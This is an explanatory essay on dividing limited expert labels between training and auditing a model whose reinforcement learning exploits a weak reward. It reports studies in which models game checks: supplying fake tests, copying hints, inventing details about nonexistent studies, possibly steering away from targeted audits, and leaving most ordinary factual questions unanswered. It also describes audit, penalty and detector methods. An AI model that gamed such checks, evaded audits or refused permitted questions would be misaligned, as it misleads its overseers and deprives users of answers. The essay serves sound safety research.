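It is better to train on expert labels when an audit has found a serious problem that cheaper changes don't fix, and the developer can set aside enough other labels to check the result. Several experiments from 2026 show that a limited number of reliable checks during training can stop a model from exploiting a weak reward. A program or another model did the checking in all of them, so they are a better guide to how to use expert labels than to how many a developer needs.

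### The case for training on every label

Auditing a model with expert labels does not by itself improve the model's answers. With 3,000 labels, auditors can establish quite precisely that 30% of the hypothetical medical model's answers are unsupported, but users will still receive those answers. In the earlier example, using the experts' verdicts as the reward raised support from 70% to 94%. Although this made audits by the same experts useless, users would still be much better off with that model.

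More approval verdicts can't replace expert verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training against a fixed check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. It proves that the full training record, including every answer, reward and gradient, looks the same whether or not the accepted answers include errors, so no monitor can detect the errors from the record alone. No correction based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without also making correct answers rarer, because the record would be the same if the correct answers and the errors were swapped. A KL penalty has the same limitation.

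Waiting may also make the problem worse. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which in an audit corresponds to the unsupported-approval rate. In Moya and colleagues' model, $q$ grows when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2>0$$

Each $\bar s$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of one group of answers: correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) or rejected ones ($N$). The product on the left is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The term with $q$ is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so a rising error rate can speed up its own growth.

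Expert labels may not have to enter the reward. A developer who reads some audited answers and rewrites the raters' guidelines also brings in information that the training record lacks. But this works only for problems that somebody can recognise and explain.

### Which tests to train on

In the earlier example, selecting models with a test raised the share of good ones from 10% to 50%, while training on the test left it near 10%. The reply to this argument is that training on a test can also make good models more common. By Bayes' rule,

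$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Training on the test usually makes passing it less informative, but it may make the model more likely to be good. If it raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by using the test only to select among models, even if every model then passed. Training on the test would also take one training run instead of five or six. A developer who can afford only one run can't select among runs.

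The original test no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the share of good models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%. The developer needs another test that played no part in training. If that test is independent and as accurate as the original was, 93% of the models that pass it are good, and it takes fewer than two runs on average to get a model that passes. If the developer held back both tests instead, 90% of the models that pass both would be good, and getting one would take about eleven runs. This comparison depends on the assumed rise to 60%, but it shows why training on some tests and holding back others can be better than holding back all of them.

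The best expert judgments to train on are probably those that a model can't easily pass without improving. For example, experts could check whether a cited trial studied patients like the one in the question. They would rarely get this wrong, and the easiest way for the model to pass is to cite a more suitable trial. Experts are easier to persuade when they judge whether the evidence as a whole establishes the answer, so that judgment is a better one to hold back from training.

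### How a few checks can change training

Moya and colleagues tested a correction on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The weak check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share correct to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

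Their correction makes the audited errors less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance, so correct answers take the errors' place. The trick of copying the hint was the same in every prompt, which probably helped the correction generalise from so few audits. The method assumes that the weak check never rejects a correct answer. In the invented medical model, 5% of all answers are supported but rejected by raters, so reducing unsupported approvals wouldn't necessarily increase overall support.

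Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, compared ways to choose which answers to check and ways to penalise failures. They used GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one task, a four-billion-parameter model wrote programs and could pass a weak check by supplying its own fake test. A stronger check ran the problem's real tests. Training ran for 40 steps from a checkpoint where 24% of answers were exploits, meaning they passed the weak check but would fail the strong one. The table shows the share of exploits in the last ten steps.

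| Answers sent to the strong check | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third of passing answers, chosen singly at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third of passing answers, in random whole groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third of passing answers, from groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | close to 0% |
| The 8 groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
| The 8 groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |

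Groups with few passes matter most because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In a group of 16, an exploit that is the only passing answer scores 3.75 standard deviations above the average. If 15 answers pass, each scores only 0.25 standard deviations above it. Catching a lone exploit therefore prevents much more reinforcement than catching one exploit among 15 passing answers.

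The size of the penalty for a caught exploit matters. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. If experts catch every exploit in a group with no correct answers and give each 0.5, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group, while training still reinforces exploits in unchecked groups. A reward of −2.5 exactly reverses the reinforcement, because it is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it.

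Too few checks can have almost no benefit. With a budget to check 10% of passing answers, the exploit rate stayed above 40% even with the best selection rule and the penalty, but it fell below 0.3% when the budget was raised to 20%.

### Frequent checks or severe penalties

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, varied how often audits occurred during training against a small reward model. Two larger reward models supplied a *gold reward*, which stood in for true quality. An audit did two things to an answer's reward. It replaced the small model's score $z_p$ with the gold reward $z_g$, and it subtracted a fine if the small model had overrated the answer by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

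$$R=z_g-F\max(0,\;z_p-z_g-\tau)$$

They audited 2%, 5% or 20% of answers at random and set $F$ to 50, 20 or 5 respectively, so the audit rate times $F$ was always 1. Because the gold reward was now used in training, they evaluated the results with two judges from a different model family. The judges preferred the trained model to the starting model 66.6% of the time without audits, and 67.2%, 70.9% and 71.4% of the time with audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. Training on the gold reward for every answer gave 75.7%.

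Rare audits with heavy penalties reduced exploitation but hardly improved the answers. The share of the small model's score gain not reflected in the gold reward fell from 41% to 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak improvement partly to noise, because a few heavily penalized answers dominated each update. A developer who trains on audits should therefore measure support as well as exploitation.

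Audits that targeted suspicious answers did no better per check than random audits. Slightly more answers than expected scored just below the threshold for a targeted audit, perhaps because the model was learning to avoid these audits, but the evidence for this was weak.

The number of checks is the main obstacle to repeating this experiment with experts. Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so even the 2% rate, which barely helped, required more than 6,000 checks, twice the 3,000 labels in the invented example.

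### Stretching labels with a detector

A developer could instead train a detector on a limited set of labels and use it to adjust every reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* describes a small neural network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer deserves its score. Its training examples of exploits come from a "Hacker" model, which learns to earn high rewards while avoiding detection. The researchers then freeze the detector and multiply each reward by a power of the estimated probability. Good answers keep about 80% of their reward, and exploits keep 5–7%.

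For one eight-billion-parameter model, ordinary training raised the rate of gaming in coding tasks from 3.8% to 56.9%. The rate reached 18.4% with the detector and 32.3% with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers. The detector worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of exploit, and detectors trained on sycophancy or excessive length were only slightly better than chance at recognising gaming in code.

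No experts took part. The method may also transfer poorly to citation support, because a detector can use only the information in the reward model's activations. GopherCite's reward model never received the source document, so a detector attached to it couldn't tell whether the document qualified or contradicted the quote. Expert labels would help more if the detector had access to the full sources.

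### Random audits that match full auditing on average

If experts can check only a random fraction $p$ of approved answers, the developer can enlarge the penalties on the ones they catch. Suppose approval earns a reward $a$, and an unsupported answer should earn $c$. Unchecked answers keep $a$, and a checked answer that turns out to be unsupported gets

$$a+\frac{c-a}{p}$$

Suppose an expert checks an answer with probability $p$, and the answer's reward is $a$ if unchecked and $a+(c-a)/p$ if checked, where $c$ is the expert's reward. Its average reward is then $(1-p)a+p\left[a+(c-a)/p\right]=c$, the same as if experts had checked everything. This is *inverse-probability correction*, the same idea as weighting oversampled strata. With $a=1$, $c=0$ and a 10% chance of a check, the answer gets −9 if checked and 1 otherwise. The average is correctly 0, but the standard deviation is 3, three times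 the difference the correction is meant to make.

In a second task, on arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues compared such corrections with their selective rule, which checks groups with few passes first. Both methods nearly eliminated exploits, but models trained with a correction for each answer scored 6.1–11.8 points lower on test problems than those trained with the selective rule, and a version that corrected whole groups scored 8.0–11.5 points lower. Checking every passing answer scored within about two points of the selective rule. The corrections match that full audit on average, so the loss came from their noise and from how the checks were allocated.

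The correction can also fail when the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does. One caught exploit with a huge penalty inflates the standard deviation and lowers the group's average, so unchecked exploits score well by comparison. With this division, 19% of answers were still exploits at the end of one run, compared with less than 1% without it.

### Why the best training sample measures badly

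Checking groups with few passes finds exploits efficiently but produces a biased sample of the model's answers. In the first five steps of the programming task, 55–63% of the answers selected by Li and colleagues' rule were exploits, compared with 44–46% in randomly chosen groups. A developer who used the selected answers as an audit sample would overstate the exploit rate by 10 percentage points or more.

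Weights can't fix this, because the rule gives many groups no chance of selection. Li and colleagues also tried a correction that favoured groups with few passes but gave every group at least a 10% chance of being checked. In its single run, the share of test problems it solved was only 1.2 points lower than with their main rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Auditors could weight a sample like that to estimate the exploit rate.

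They could even use it to measure the checkpoint that produced it, since that checkpoint wrote the answers before their labels affected training, but measuring later checkpoints requires different experts.

### What changes when experts do the checking

Li and colleagues used programs that needed little compute as their strong checks, and treated them as free of mistakes. Experts are slow and can make mistakes. One run in the arithmetic task used 1,498 labels over 40 steps, or about 37 per step, and each step took about three minutes. If an expert needed 15 minutes per answer, each step would require more than nine hours of expert time. It is more practical to collect labels between rounds of training and use them to improve the reward model or train a detector.

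Mistaken penalties would also be common, because about a fifth of the approved answers that the hypothetical experts find unsupported are actually supported. Penalizing these answers heavily could teach the model to avoid good but difficult sources, so a second expert should confirm a failure before a large penalty is applied.

A model might also learn to avoid unsupported claims by not answering. Wang and colleagues ran experiments without audits, using two small reward models that did not check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the other to displays of care. Models trained with the first reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and places in at least 97% of tests. Models trained with the second did this far less often, but left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model. A reward for supported claims therefore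 needs to count an unnecessary non-answer as a failure.

### Dividing 3,000 labels

A developer can divide the labels between training and measurement by randomly assigning prompts to a *training pool* or an *audit pool* before anyone labels the answers. If people chose after seeing the labels, they might send the most alarming answers to training, and the audit would then make the model look better than it is. Prompts that depend on the same source should go into the same pool, and the two pools need different experts.

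Experts can concentrate on answers in the training pool that are likely to be unsupported, while the audit pool keeps its own random sampling plan. The table shows what different splits leave for five audits of the invented model. There is also a separate baseline the same size as each audit, and the prompts are different every time. The last column gives the 95% margin around a support rate of 70% at the final checkpoint.

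| Training labels | Audit labels | Answers per audit | Minimum detectable change in the gap | Margin on final support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 600 | 7 points | ±3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 8.6 points | ±4.5 points |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 300 | 10 points | ±5.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 12 points | ±6.4 points |
| 2,700 | 300 | 60 | 22 points | ±11.6 points |

Splitting the expert labels evenly between training and auditing still leaves a usable audit, though it would usually miss the gap growing from 10 points to 15. Two audits of 750 answers each could detect a change of about 6 points, but would detect it later in training. With only 300 audit labels, the developer could hardly tell whether the training labels had helped.

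Splitting expert labels between training and the audit may hurt training less than it hurts the audit. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. If that holds here, training on 1,500 labels instead of 3,000 loses only about 4% of the gain. But they studied comparisons, a different kind of label, and their rule implies that even a few labels help, whereas Li and colleagues' 10% budget achieved very little. A developer with too few labels to change the model through training should use them all for the audit.

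The developer can also change the split during training. They could use every label for measurement until an audit shows too many unsupported approvals, then divide later batches about evenly between measurement and training. If support is already good enough, training on the labels would improve it little.

### When both groups of experts miss the same things

Using separate experts for the audit helps only with mistakes that the two groups don't share. In the earlier example, 6.3% of answers are still unsupported after training on the experts' verdicts. If the audit experts have the same specificity as the training experts (0.85) but make their mistakes independently, they will catch most of these, or 5.4% of all answers. If they miss half of the answers that fooled the training experts, they catch 3.2%. If they miss all of them, a larger audit pool doesn't help.

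Both groups could judge the same 200 planted errors before training starts. With a specificity of 0.85, each group would miss about 30. If their mistakes were independent, only four or five errors would be missed by both groups, so 20 shared misses would strongly suggest that the groups tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap could still grow during training, because training rewards whatever persuades the training experts, and much of that may also persuade other specialists.

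Judges who follow the same instructions can miss the same problems, even when the judges are very different. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three language models from different companies, none of which had supplied the training reward, compared a model's answers to medical prompts before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the training rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate. The judges were models, but specialists who follow the same checklist could easily make the same mistake.

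The audit experts should therefore work from the definition of support rather than the training experts' checklist. Recruiting some of them from another discipline would also help. A statistician may notice a weak trial design that two panels of cardiologists would accept, and a pharmacist may notice that the cited dose doesn't suit the patient.
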